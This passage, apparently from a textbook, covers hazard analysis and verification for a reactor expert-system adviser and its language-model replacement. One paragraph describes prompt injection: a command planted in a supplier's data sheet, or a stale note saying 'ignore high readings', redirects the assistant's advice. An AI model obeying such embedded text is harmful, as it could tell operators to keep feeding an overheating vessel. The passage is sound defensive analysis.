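The same words apply to the editing path. An engineer tired of unnecessary messages might raise the threshold for "high" from 80 to 90 °C, a case of *more*. That cuts the margin below the 95 °C trip from 15 °C to 5 °C. If the temperature rises at a steady 3 °C a minute, the operator has 100 seconds between the first advice and the trip instead of five minutes.

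### Working back with a fault tree

A HAZOP team starts from a deviation and looks for both its causes and its consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from one unwanted event and works back through everything that could cause it. Here the event is "the adviser recommends continuing the feed while the vessel is overheating".

R3 must fire for this to happen, and R3 fires only after R2. So three conditions must hold together: the temperature reads high, the flow reads normal, and R4 either does not fire or ranks below R3. Engineers join such conditions with an AND gate. The second condition has two possible causes, which they join with an OR gate. Either the flow is normal and scale is keeping the heat in, or the flow has failed and the meter is stuck.

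Some invented figures show why the tree is worth drawing. Suppose scale causes one in 20 dangerous situations, and the temperature rises too slowly for R4 in half of those. Scale then causes the adviser to give wrong advice in 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of dangerous situations. Suppose also that lost coolant flow causes half of dangerous situations, the meter sticks at "normal" in one in 500 of those, and the temperature again rises too slowly half the time. That adds 0.5 × 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

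The company's target was 0.0002. The figure for the stuck meter alone is 2.5 times the target, and the figure for the scale is 125 times the target. If the engine ranks R3 above R4, a fast rise no longer protects anyone and both figures double. Buying a better flow meter would hardly change the total. Changing R3 to "if the temperature sensor is suspect, stop the feed until a second sensor confirms that the vessel is cool" would remove both causes, but the plant would lose some production whenever the sensor really had drifted.

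Broomfield (1997) argued in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering* that neither direction of search is practical on its own for a larger system. Tracing every hazard down to events in the program, or every event up to a hazard, creates too many branches. Broomfield's method first picks out the subsystems that matter for safety and uses fault trees to find what they must do. It then sets out the operating tasks in time order and examines them using the principles of HAZOP and of failure mode and effects analysis, which works through the ways each part can fail.

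The criteria for choosing and adapting these techniques came from more than 300 computer-related incidents. Broomfield tried the method on a printing machine and on the disinfection system of a water treatment plant and judged it effective, but acknowledged that the framework for assessing requirements had not been proved complete. A framework built from past incidents may well miss new kinds of failure.

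### Unsafe actions without a broken part

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part may have worked as designed. The analyst treats people and programs as controllers, lists the actions each can take and the feedback each receives, and looks for circumstances that would make an action unsafe. STPA distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action.

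A controller may fail to provide a needed action. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a chemical reactor that overheated after a faulty component signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer responded by keeping everything it controlled unchanged. The catalyst had just started the reaction, so the reactor needed more cooling water, but the cooling valve did not move. The reactor overheated, and the relief valves opened and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Loose wording in a hazard study can create a hazard, as it did here. The HAZOP study had required that the controlled variables should not change after a failure. The programmer took this to mean the valve positions, but the cooling valve had to move to hold the temperature steady.

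The second kind is an action given in a situation where it causes harm, as when R3 recommends feeding a hot vessel. The encyclopaedia's example is a torpedo designed to explode if it turned through 180 degrees, so that it could not come back and hit the ship that fired it. One torpedo stuck in its tube and exploded on board when the captain turned the ship for home.

Third, a controller may act too early, too late or in the wrong order. When a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in 1993, its computer blocked reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft, until sensors on both sets of landing gear registered the plane's weight. The plane touched down on its right wheel first, so the computer prevented effective braking for nine seconds. Designers had added this lock after an earlier accident in which reverse thrust engaged in flight.

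The fourth kind is an action that stops too soon or lasts too long, and checking for it reveals a new hazard at the reactor. Suppose the vessel is at 90 °C with normal flow, its temperature is rising by 3 °C a minute, and the engine ranks R4 above R3. The display then shows "stop the feed". If the rise slows to 1.9 °C a minute, R4 no longer applies and the display changes to "continue the feed", although the vessel is still heating and is less than three minutes from its trip.

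The revised R3 prevents that reversal, but once the temperature falls to 80 °C, no rule applies and the screen goes blank. The operator may then restart the feed while the vessel still contains unreacted chemical. The adviser cannot allow for this because it has no reading of the feed valve or of how much chemical has gone in. Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst addressed such cases with a constraint that the relevant readings must go back to the expert system after a decision.

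### A hazard table for the reactor

The team can now collect its findings. These rows start from the original rules and leave out deviations that would only cost production.

| | Link | Deviation | Possible result | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor to fact | *Less*: re-ranged transmitter shows 95 °C as 71 °C | No advice | Compare with the trip's reading |
| 2 | Sensor to fact | *Other than*: flow meter stuck at "normal" | "Continue the feed" without cooling | Revise R3; add a second flow signal |
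| 3 | Fact to conclusion | *Other than*: adviser blames the sensor when scale is the cause | "Continue the feed" | Revise R3 |
| 4 | Fact to conclusion | *As well as*: R3 and R4 both fire | Advice depends on ranking | Rank "stop" above "continue" |
| 5 | Conclusion to display | *Late*: slow reasoning in an unusual upset | Too little time to act | Set a time limit, then show an alarm |
| 6 | Conclusion to display | Stops too soon: "stop" disappears at 80 °C | Operator feeds a vessel full of unreacted chemical | Hold the advice until the operator has checked the contents |
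| 7 | Operator to plant | *As well as*: operator also bypasses the trip | No independent protection | Require a second person for a bypass |
| 8 | Editing | *More*: "high" raised to 90 °C | Margin falls to 5 °C | Review every edit and rerun old cases |

Rows 2 and 3 lead to the same change in R3, so that change is the obvious place to start. Row 7 also needs attention, even if it is rare, because the adviser's target was calculated with credit for the trip.

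### A language model in place of the rules

A learned model changes the editing path, where people now collect data, label them, train the model and release it. Guide words apply to each step. *Part of* might mean that the thousand past batches used for training contain no vessel with scale on its jacket. If scale causes trouble in one batch in 2,000, the chance that 1,000 batches include no example is 0.9995 to the power 1,000, or about 61 per cent. *Other than* might mean that somebody labelled a near-runaway as a normal batch. The fault tree also becomes shorter and less useful, because its branches end at "the model gave a wrong output", with no rule beneath to inspect.

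Suppose the company replaces the rules with a language-model assistant. It receives the same two readings, searches the plant's procedures, shift logs and suppliers' data sheets, and answers the operator's questions in prose, but it cannot move the valve. (A later section covers models that can act through software tools and the unauthorised actions that may result.) The team goes through the table again.

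| | Hazard | Status | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Re-ranged transmitter | Unchanged | It receives the same false temperature |
| 2 | Stuck flow meter | Unchanged | It receives the same false flow |
| 3 | Sensor blamed when scale is the cause | Changed | Engineers have no R3 to rewrite; they adjust instructions, documents or training and test again |
| 4 | Conflicting advice | Changed | One smooth paragraph may hide the conflict |
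| 5 | Slow answer | Changed | The delay depends on the length of the answer and perhaps on a supplier's network |
| 6 | "Stop" withdrawn too soon | Changed | The warning scrolls out of sight, or the operator never asks again |
| 7 | Bypassed trip | Unchanged | The same operator can reach the same switch |
| 8 | Bad edit | Changed | A new version from the supplier can alter every answer at once |
| 9 | Invented facts | New | The answer includes a reading or a check that never existed |
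| 10 | Different answers to the same question | New | The advice may change although the plant has not |
| 11 | Instructions hidden in documents | New | Text meant as information changes the advice |

The old remedies for rows 1 and 7 still apply. For row 2, a second flow signal still helps, but there is no longer an R3 to revise. Row 8 is a larger version of what Jones feared from teleservice. When a supplier altered a control program in 1990, somebody could compare the changed lines with the old ones, but a new model may behave differently in ways that only new tests would reveal.

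In the rule-based adviser, every fact comes from an instrument, the operator or a named rule, so an engineer can trace it. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a likely sentence can be false. It might write "the jacket was descaled on Monday" because many maintenance reports contain such sentences. If the operator believes it, they will rule out scale as an explanation. The display can reduce this hazard by taking every reading and maintenance date directly from the plant's records and marking any statement in the answer that no record supports.

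Row 10 is included because many products choose each next word partly at random. Suppose the assistant correctly answers "stop" in 95 per cent of attempts on one dangerous case and answers "continue" in the rest. If the attempts are independent, a tester who tries the case ten times has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing only "stop". An operator who wants to finish the batch may keep asking, and three attempts have a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³) of producing at least one "continue". Engineers can often turn off the random choice, but a small change in the wording of the question may still change the answer.

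Hidden instructions require the largest change to the original drawing. In a rule-based system, a sentence in the shift log cannot alter the knowledge base unless somebody edits the rules. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text, and it may follow a sentence that the company meant only as information. An attacker could exploit this by putting a command into a supplier's data sheet. An honest note can have the same effect. Suppose an operator wrote "ignore high readings on this vessel, sensor faulty" last month, and a fitter has since replaced the sensor. The assistant may still follow the note and recommend continuing the feed. The team therefore has to add everyone who can write a searchable document to the editing path in its drawing, or limit the search to approved documents.

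### Language models as authors of hazard analyses

Programs helped with hazard analysis long before language models existed. EXPRESS, the EDF tool that built fault trees for Paluel, started from a list of components and connections that engineers had read off a system diagram, and from facts about how each component worked. According to the IAEA volume, it grouped components whose failure had the same effect, usually a blockage or a leak. It then generated simple rules, for example that an external leak from a tank means the loss of a certain flow path, and chained backwards from the unwanted event to assemble the tree. Engineers entered the unwanted event and conditions such as the electricity supply, and had to settle assumptions such as whether there was time to send somebody to the spot.

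That method is thorough within narrow limits. EXPRESS would not miss a valve through fatigue, but special problems got into the tree only if somebody wrote them in. Another project listed in CORDIS planned a tool to screen a design before its hazard study, using a collection of design choices that had turned out badly. The project also planned to investigate how the tool would change the way people did these studies.

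A language model has roughly the opposite strengths. It can suggest hazards of any kind that appeared in its training text, from static electricity to a badly written handover note, but nothing makes it check every component. Engineers can make it more systematic by giving it one link and one guide word at a time.

To judge the results, a company needs to know how complete and accurate they are. Suppose a team of engineers finds 50 hazards in a design. A language model, working separately, lists 60 entries, of which 45 are real hazards. Of those 45, 35 are also on the team's list. The model's accuracy is 45 ÷ 60 = 75 per cent. Its completeness, measured against the team's list, is 35 ÷ 50 = 70 per cent.

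The second figure is measured against the team's list, which lacks 10 real hazards that the model found. Together they found 50 + 45 − 35 = 60 hazards, of which the team found 83 per cent and the model 75 per cent. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many both missed. If the model found 70 per cent of all hazards, as it did of the team's, the total would be 45 / 0.70, or about 64, and about four hazards would be on neither list.

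This estimate assumes that hazards the team misses are no harder for the model to find than any others, which is doubtful because the model learned from text that engineers wrote and may overlook the same hazards. Twenty more hazards too obscure for either to find would leave every figure in the example unchanged, so four is better read as a minimum. The engineers should also write their list before they see the model's. Otherwise the overlap grows and the estimate of missed hazards shrinks, even though nobody has become better at finding them.

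Running the model several times helps only if the runs miss different hazards. If each run had an independent 70 per cent chance of finding any given hazard, three runs would together find 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. But if every run finds the same 70 per cent, three runs find no more than one. A trial therefore needs to report which hazards each run found. It also needs to report the severity of each hazard, since a model could find 70 per cent of the hazards and still miss the thermal runaway.

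An imaginary safeguard in the draft is a more serious error than an imaginary hazard, which wastes a few minutes of a meeting before somebody crosses it out. If the draft for row 1 includes "a separate alarm warns the operator at 85 °C", and the reactor has no such alarm, the team may move on from a real hazard without adding the alarm. Somebody has to check each safeguard in the draft against the plant's drawings, and preferably go and look at the equipment.

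## Checking rules, data and documents for errors

The team that studied the reactor adviser found the conflict between R3 and R4 by talking through one upset at a time. That is practical for four rules but not for thousands, so in the 1980s researchers wrote programs that search a rule base for contradictions and gaps. Because these programs use no knowledge of chemistry, they take little effort to run but will pass a false rule.

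### Faults in a rule base

The definitions in Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, and those of Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, differ slightly in wording but cover much the same faults. The reactor's rules, with a few invented additions, can illustrate them:

- Conflict: rules reach incompatible conclusions in the same situation, as R3 and R4 do when a hot vessel with normal coolant flow is heating fast.
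- Redundancy: engineers could delete a rule without changing any advice. A second copy of R1 would be redundant.
- Subsumption: one rule already covers everything that a narrower rule covers. "If the temperature is high, the flow is low and the temperature is rising fast, stop the feed" adds nothing to R1.
- Circularity: a chain of rules leads back to its own start. Suppose one rule suspects the flow meter whenever the temperature sensor is suspect, and another does the reverse. Once either instrument comes under suspicion, each rule keeps supplying the other's reason.
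- Missing case: the plant can produce a set of readings for which no rule applies.
- Unreachable rule: no real situation meets the rule's conditions. "If the flow is blocked, stop the feed" never fires if the meter reports only "low" or "normal".

Redundant and subsumed rules cause problems when an engineer later corrects one version of a rule and overlooks the other. Until then, the system gives the same advice as it would without the duplication.

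A decision table exposes many of these faults by listing every combination of conditions. In this example, the temperature is high or not, it is rising fast or not, and the flow meter shows low flow, shows normal flow or sends no reading, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The table merges a few that give the same result.

| Temperature | Coolant flow | Rising fast | Rules that fire | Advice |
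|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | No | R1 | Stop |
| High | Low | Yes | R1, R4 | Stop |
| High | Normal | No | R2, R3 | Continue |
| High | Normal | Yes | R2, R3, R4 | Continue and stop |
| High | No reading | No | None | None |
| High | No reading | Yes | R4 | Stop |
| Not high | Low | No | None | None |
| Not high | Normal or no reading | No | None | None |
| Not high | Any | Yes | R4 | Stop |

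The table shows the conflict and a gap that the hazard study missed. When the flow reading is lost, neither R1 nor R2 can fire. A vessel at 86 °C and heating by 1.5 °C a minute would then be six minutes from its trip with the screen blank. Engineers could fill this gap with a rule that stops the feed when the temperature is high and the flow is unknown. The table also draws attention to the cool vessel with low flow, which is harder to judge. The vessel may need no action, or the reaction may be about to start without cooling, so a chemist has to decide what the advice should be.

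One of the first programs to build such tables checked the rules of ONCOCIN, an adviser on cancer treatment. Rushby (1988) describes in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* how the program grouped rules by the fact they set, listed every combination of the conditions in each group, and treated any combination without a rule as a possible omission. Rushby, of SRI International, was writing for NASA, which was interested in expert systems for airliner cockpits.

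Many checkers compared rules only in pairs, looking for two with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions. Such a program would miss the contradiction between R3 and R4. R3 needs a suspect sensor and R4 needs a fast rise, so their conditions look unrelated, and the conclusion that the sensor is suspect comes from a third rule, R2. Lydiard thought indirect contradictions like this were certain to be much more common than direct ones.

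A method by Bellman and Walter, which Rushby restates in ordinary logic, does find the conflict. For each piece of advice, the program collects every set of conditions that leads to it, tracing them back to the readings:

continue = high AND normal flow

stop = (high AND low flow) OR rising fast

No situation should satisfy both lines, so the program joins them with AND and looks for one that does. The flow cannot be low and normal at once, which leaves:

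high AND normal flow AND rising fast

A real vessel can meet those three conditions, so the rules conflict. To find missing cases, the program joins the two lines with OR and looks for a situation that makes the result false. In one such situation, the temperature is high and rising slowly while the flow meter sends no reading.

Automatic theorem provers can check whether rules are complete. Rushby tried one on an example from Bellman and Walter in which the rules covered values below and above 6 but, in one situation, omitted 6 itself. The prover could not show that the rules were complete. After Rushby changed "less than 6" to "6 or less", it proved them complete in a couple of seconds. Engineers at the reactor would make the same mistake if they wrote rules for temperatures above and below 80 °C but not for 80 °C itself.

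The checker also has to account for how the inference engine fires rules. The rules "if the temperature is high, stop the feed" and "if the temperature is high and the sensor is suspect, do not stop the feed" are logically consistent, since both hold whenever the temperature isn't high. But an engine that fires every rule it can will give contradictory instructions when the temperature is high and the sensor is suspect. Rushby complained that none of the checking methods of the time came with a formal definition of consistency, and *Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) developed one.

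### Why nobody can check every case

Twelve combinations of inputs fit on a page, but twenty yes-or-no inputs give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. A computer can run a million cases and report every contradiction, but an expert must judge whether the advice is right. At one case a minute, checking every combination of twenty inputs would take an expert about 11 years, working 1,600 hours a year.

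The IAEA working group of 1988 found no definite solution to this "combinatory explosion" in the scientific literature. It recommended splitting the knowledge base into parts small enough to verify completely, then linking them and testing the links. For example, splitting twenty inputs into four groups of five leaves 4 × 32 = 128 combinations to check. If each group passes on one of three results ("stop", "continue" or nothing), the links add 3⁴ = 81 combinations, for a total of 209 checks instead of a million.

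This works only if the results that a group passes on include everything the other groups need. Suppose engineers put R1, R2 and R3 in a cooling group and R4 in a trend group. Neither group contains a conflict, and the contradiction appears when the link brings "continue" and "stop" together. A test of the links would catch that, but it might miss a difference in meaning. For example, the cooling group could pass on the fact "temperature sensor suspect" to indicate an unconfirmed reading, while the rules in another group treat it as indicating a broken sensor.

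Froscher and Jacob, whose work Rushby describes, wanted developers to write down what other groups of rules could assume about every shared fact. An engineer could then change one group without understanding the whole rule base, as long as those statements stayed true. With this addition, the IAEA's advice is sound for plant whose parts affect one another in few ways. It helps less with severe upsets, which tend to involve several systems at once. The working group also wanted engineers to study how to divide the knowledge before choosing how to represent it, and few owners of a large old rule base will have done that.

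### Consistent rules can still be false

Rules can pass every check described so far and still not match the real world. An adviser whose only rule is "always continue the feed" would pass because it has no conflicts, redundancy or missing cases. The IAEA group therefore listed fidelity to the real world separately from consistency and completeness. R2 lacks fidelity because it does not account for scale on the jacket.

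To test fidelity, reviewers need something outside the rule base, such as plant records, an expert or a model of the equipment. Rushby describes Pearce's comparison of two systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical supply. One had 110 hand-written rules. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The other had 75 rules that a program generated from a model of how the supply worked. The checker found no problems, the system diagnosed all 14 failures, and development took half as long.

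Fourteen failures is a small sample, and a simulator that shared the model's assumptions would have favoured the system built from the model. Still, there is good reason to expect some advantage. A chemist who reads a model of heat passing from the vessel through the jacket wall into the water may well ask what happens when the wall is dirty, a question that R2 alone doesn't prompt. Stored numbers also need to be compared with outside sources, and a later section describes the data errors in DUST-EXPERT.

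### Specifying a system whose best behaviour nobody can state

A tester needs to know what counts as a wrong answer. Rushby observed that expert systems generally had no written requirements, so users might not notice a failure until, for example, someone took the engine apart. Developers often replied that they couldn't specify expertise in advance. Rushby proposed separating the parts of the specification that developers could write exactly from the part they couldn't.

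Service requirements cover matters such as input formats, speed and explanations, and can be as strict as those for any other program. Competency requirements concern the knowledge. Rushby divided these into desired competency, meaning how well the system should perform, and minimum competency, meaning how badly it may perform. For the reactor adviser they might look like this:

| Requirement | Example | How to check it |
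|---|---|---|
| Service | Display advice within 10 seconds of a new reading | Measure the time |
| Minimum competency | Never display "continue the feed" while the temperature reads high, unless a second sensor shows that the vessel is cool | Trace or prove it through the rules |
| Desired competency | Identify the cause of a high temperature as often as the plant's senior chemists do | Compare answers on the same cases |

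Rushby's example of a minimum requirement came from AALPS, which planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could define the best loading plan, but engineers could require the aircraft to stay balanced at every stage of a parachute drop. A separate program could calculate the centre of gravity for any plan AALPS produced.

A short trace of the reactor rules is enough to show the error. R3 fires only after R2, which fires only when the temperature is high, so the original rules violate the minimum requirement every time they recommend continuing. The revised R3 satisfies the requirement.

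For larger systems, Rushby proposed proof by induction and demonstrated it on three rules from a toy program that packs groceries. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. Large items weigh up to 4 lb, the others weigh up to 2 lb, and a bag may break at 30 lb. Testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs. Rushby instead showed that an empty bag is safe, then checked whether each rule could turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rules for large and medium items can load at most 24 lb each (6 × 4 and 12 × 2). The rule for small items fails because a bag with 14 of them may weigh 28 lb and still not be full, so another 2 lb item can bring it to 30 lb.

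Developers still need a comparison with people to set the desired competency, and Rushby's cases show how easily they can get it wrong. Evaluators of MYCIN, an adviser on treating infections, mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and asked experts to judge them all without knowing their source. The experts approved 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations and no more than 62.5 per cent of any person's, so a pass mark of 90 per cent would have been unreasonable. But the evaluation used only ten cases, which were enough to suggest that MYCIN could perform well but far too few to establish how often it performed badly.

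The developers of R1, which chose the components for VAX computers, had planned to test it on 50 orders in each round. They used the ten most recent orders instead, many of them trivial, and accepted the system after five rounds. A year later, a person was still reviewing R1's output and changing 40 to 50 per cent of it.

Rushby also suggested a lower bound for desired competency. In a study of students' grades at the University of Oregon, expert judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37, while adding up the predictors with equal weights scored 0.60. Since such a sum can outperform experts, it should be the minimum standard for an expert system to beat. At the reactor, the equivalent of the sum is a simple alarm that signals operators to stop the feed above 80 °C. The adviser is worth its extra hazards only if it saves good batches without missing dangerous ones that the alarm would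 catch.

### An experiment on finding faults

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) paid the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to work out how nuclear companies should check expert systems. SAIC's eight-volume report, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316), appeared in 1995. A survey of existing practice for EPRI found that developers almost always left checking until the system was complete, and then usually relied on unsystematic tests. The project identified 153 techniques for checking conventional software. According to the user's manual written for EPRI, these could check every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which needed special tools.

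The fourth volume describes an experiment on whether such tools helped people. Over three days, 20 participants looked for problems in two real nuclear expert systems. One tracked the emergency operating procedures of a boiling-water reactor, and the other assessed the safety of a pressurised-water reactor. The participants came from three utilities, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training centre, the University of Maryland, the contractor EG&G Idaho and SAIC itself. The organisers assigned ten people to each system and trained them all in four methods. Some methods involved grouping the requirements and tracing them to items in the knowledge base, and others involved inspecting the knowledge base directly. Half of the people on each system worked only by hand, and the other half also received the results of automated checks.

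The researchers had planted faults in both systems. Preece reports that participants with tool results found almost twice as many of these faults as those without, in 18 per cent less time and with half as many false alarms. Those with results from VERITE, a working checker, found 59 per cent of the faults, and those with results from MetaCheck found 69 per cent. This implies that people working by hand found roughly a third.

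MetaCheck was not a working program, so the researchers simulated what it would report if it also had engineering information about the plant. According to EPRI, the most effective tool is based on such information. A checker with knowledge of the plant can flag a rule as possibly false even if it contradicts nothing else in the rule base. But a simulated tool may well perform better than any real one could. Each group also had only five people, and some participants worked for the firm that ran the study. The result is good evidence that tools help, but weaker evidence of how much. Even with MetaCheck, people missed three in ten faults, and the test included only kinds of fault that the researchers had been able to imagine.

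The experiment did not compare checking with running test cases. Other studies that Preece summarises did, again with planted faults.

| Study | System | Method | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIC | Two nuclear advisers | VERITE | 59% |
| SAIC | Two nuclear advisers | MetaCheck (simulated) | 69% |
| University of Minnesota | 41 rules on chip manufacturing | Simple checker, comparing pairs of rules | 19–38% |
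| University of Minnesota | 41 rules on chip manufacturing | Tests based on the requirements | 62–92% |
| University of Savoie | 207 rules on satellite batteries | Consistency checker | At least 35% |
| University of Savoie | 207 rules on satellite batteries | Completeness checker | At least 27% |
| University of Savoie | 207 rules on satellite batteries | Program that generates test cases | At least 27% |
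| University of Savoie | 207 rules on satellite batteries | All three tools | At least 61% |

The ranges for Minnesota depend on whether the fault arose in the specification, the design or the implementation. Testing worked well there partly because the system was small enough to test exhaustively. The satellite system was too large for that, and its test generator was meant to exercise at most 46 per cent of the rules.

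The Savoie study is the most useful to a company choosing its methods. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe eight kinds of planted fault, including typing errors, wrong numbers, missing conditions and deleted rules. Different people planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of the system, without considering what the tools could detect. Fewer than 29 per cent of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so a company that bought only the best tool would have missed many that the others caught. However, the researchers treated the original system as correct and discarded any warning that the tools also gave for it. A company with a new rule base has no correct copy for comparison, so its engineers would have to investigate the false alarms as well.

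Checkers also found faults that nobody had planted. A tool called COVER reported 40 conflicts, 17 missing cases, 5 redundancies and 4 circular chains in DISPLAN, a health-care planning system with 405 rules and other items. Some of these may have been harmless, but Preece reports that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in each of the four working systems studied.

### Training data and proofs about small networks

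SAIC said its guidelines also apply to neural networks, since much of any artificial intelligence system is conventional code. That is true of the software around a network, but the trained weights contain no rules to compare, so engineers have to look for the equivalent faults in the training data and the network's behaviour.

To look for missing cases, engineers can count how many past batches fall into each row of the decision table. A row with no batches is a gap, although the network will still produce an answer there. The network also responds to differences within a row, such as between 81 °C and 94 °C, so a row that contains batches can still have gaps. Dividing each of five readings into ten bands would show these smaller gaps, but it gives 100,000 combinations, and a thousand batches with one record each would leave at least 99,000 of them empty. Engineers therefore have to decide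 which gaps matter, and the hazard study is the best guide. Counting also can't reveal a gap in something nobody recorded, such as scale on the jacket.

In a network's training data, conflicting labels are the counterpart of conflicting rules. Suppose two engineers separately label the same 200 batches as normal or near-runaway, and each marks ten as near-runaway. They could agree on 190 of the 200 batches, or 95 per cent, but on only five of the 15 that either of them thought dangerous. A reviewer should ask for agreement on the dangerous cases separately, since the network will learn from whichever labels the company keeps. Duplicates matter too, because if the same batch appears in both the training data and the test data, the network can score well by remembering it.

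Rushby's minimum requirements apply well to networks because they concern only inputs and outputs. For the hydrogen adviser that Flehmig and colleagues described in 2026, engineers might require that a larger leak never reduces the forecast amount of gas when everything else is equal. They can test this requirement on many pairs of cases and, if the network is small, may be able to prove that the network meets it.

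Imagine a network with two inputs, *a*, the number of degrees above 80 °C, and *r*, the rise in degrees a minute. It has two internal units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + 2*r* − 6)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* − 3*r*)

score = *h*₁ − 0.5*h*₂

The display shows "stop the feed" when the score is above zero. The second unit has learned something like R2, since it lowers the score when the temperature is high but hardly rising. The company wants proof that the display shows "stop the feed" whenever the vessel is between 90 and 95 °C and heating by 2 to 4 °C a minute, so *a* runs from 10 to 15 and *r* from 2 to 4.

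Engineers can calculate the lowest possible score from the ends of those ranges. The smallest value of *h*₁ is 10 + 4 − 6 = 8, and the largest value of *h*₂ is 15 − 6 = 9. The score is therefore at least 8 − 4.5 = 3.5, which proves the requirement for every temperature and rate in the range, including untested values.

The method fails if the range extends down to 84 °C. The smallest *h*₁ is then 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, and the lower limit on the score becomes 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. The network is still safe, but the calculation combines the *h*₁ of a vessel at 84 °C with the *h*₂ of a vessel at 95 °C, and no vessel is at both temperatures. Splitting the range at 89 °C solves the problem. The score is at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 from 84 to 89 °C, and at least 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 from 89 to 95 °C.

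The work of splitting can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Each internal unit of this kind is either at zero or above it, so 20 units have up to 1,048,576 on-off patterns, the same number as 20 yes-or-no inputs, although an exact proof may not need to examine every pattern. The engineers also have to state the requirement in terms of the inputs. That is easy for temperatures, but for the camera that stops a bin lift, nobody can write "a worker is in the danger zone" as a set of limits on the brightness of each pixel. Engineers might prove that a slight change in brightness never alters the camera's output for a particular picture, but this would not show that the output was correct. Likewise, a proof about the reactor network does not protect against a re-ranged transmitter.

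### Documents behind a language model

Some firms in HSE's 2025 survey already used language models to answer workers' safety questions in real time. Where the model searches plant documents for its answers, those documents serve partly as a knowledge base, although nobody wrote them for a machine to combine. Engineers need to check the documents, which ones the search returns, and the answers the model produces from them.

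Contradictory limits are the easiest fault to look for. A company can extract every limit into a register with the equipment, quantity, value and revision, then search for entries that give different values for the same quantity on the same equipment. This pairwise check has the same weakness as the early rule checkers. For example, an operating procedure may require operators to stop the feed above 80 °C, while a maintenance instruction requires them to disregard any sensor awaiting calibration. The two documents contain no contradictory limits, but an assistant that reads both may reproduce R3.

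A language model can search for such contradictions by reading documents two at a time. A set of 500 documents contains 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 ÷ 2). If the model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1 per cent of them, engineers have about 1,250 false alarms to investigate. Grouping the documents by vessel, with ten for each of 50 vessels, and comparing only within groups reduces the number of pairs to 2,250 and the false alarms to about 22. As with the IAEA's advice on splitting a rule base, the drawback is that the model does not compare documents from different groups, so site-wide instructions have to go into every group.

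Outdated procedures need a different check, because a search for contradictions may miss an old procedure if its replacement is worded differently. File dates are unreliable, since somebody may have scanned a 1998 procedure last week. The company should let the assistant search only documents that their owners have confirmed as current. After each revision, a tester can ask a question whose answer has changed and see whether the assistant still gives the old answer. Rushby recommended altering test inputs slightly to find unstable answers, and testers can do the same by asking each question in several ways.

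Even when the model has the right document, it may write something the document does not support. Reviewers can split an answer into separate statements and look for a passage that supports each one. Suppose a typical answer contains five statements, each with a 2 per cent chance of lacking support. If the errors are independent, about 10 per cent of answers (1 − 0.98⁵) contain at least one unsupported statement. If an automatic check catches 80 per cent of unsupported statements, about 2 per cent of answers still contain one. Many of those errors will be harmless, but the company allows a probability of only 0.0002 for dangerously wrong advice, which is a hundredth of that 2 per cent. It would therefore need evidence that no more than 1 in 100 of the remaining errors is dangerous.

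Checking an answer's statements one by one can also miss omissions. A procedure might allow operators to restart the feed below 80 °C once they have checked the vessel for unreacted chemical. The answer "you can restart the feed below 80 °C" has a supporting passage, but it omits the check that prevents a runaway reaction. Reviewers therefore also need to check that the answer includes the conditions and warnings in the passage. Even an answer that includes every condition is wrong if the procedure itself is wrong.

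A company can test how well its own checks work the way SAIC did. It can copy its documents, then change 25 limits, delete some warnings and restore a few withdrawn procedures in the copy. Half of a group of engineers then looks for the faults by hand and the other half uses a tool, while somebody records the time taken, the faults found and the false alarms. The company must keep the altered copy out of the assistant that operators use.

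## Estimating the failure rate by testing

Correcting rules, data and documents improves the reactor adviser but does not show how often the remaining errors will matter. The company's target was for the adviser to give dangerously wrong advice in no more than 0.0002 of dangerous situations, or one in 5,000. To check whether the adviser meets this target, engineers have to run it on many cases and count the failures, and even a run with no failures supports only a limited claim about the failure rate.

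### How software can have a failure probability

A pump fails at unpredictable times because its parts wear out, but software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1991) observe in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that software faults are present from the beginning, and that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Engineers call software failures systematic because the same inputs in the same state normally produce the same wrong answer.

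The original reactor rules have a failure probability because nobody can predict which situation the plant will produce next, not because the rules are random. Using the fault tree's invented figures, that probability is 0.0255 (0.025 from scale and 0.0005 from a stuck flow meter). At a plant with softer water, where scale never forms, the same rules would have a failure probability of about 0.0005, roughly fifty times lower.

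A program's failure probability depends on its operational profile, which is the mix of cases it handles in real use and how often each occurs. Rushby gives the example of a text editor that has a 0.97 chance of running for eight hours without failure when a secretary uses it, but only 0.83 when a hacker does.

Engineers also can't build in a safety margin as they would with a steel beam. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that is right at 79 °C and 81 °C may be wrong at 80 °C. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this lack of continuity as one reason software is hard to validate. Particular combinations of events that testers may not think of cause the failures.

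### How many tests without a failure

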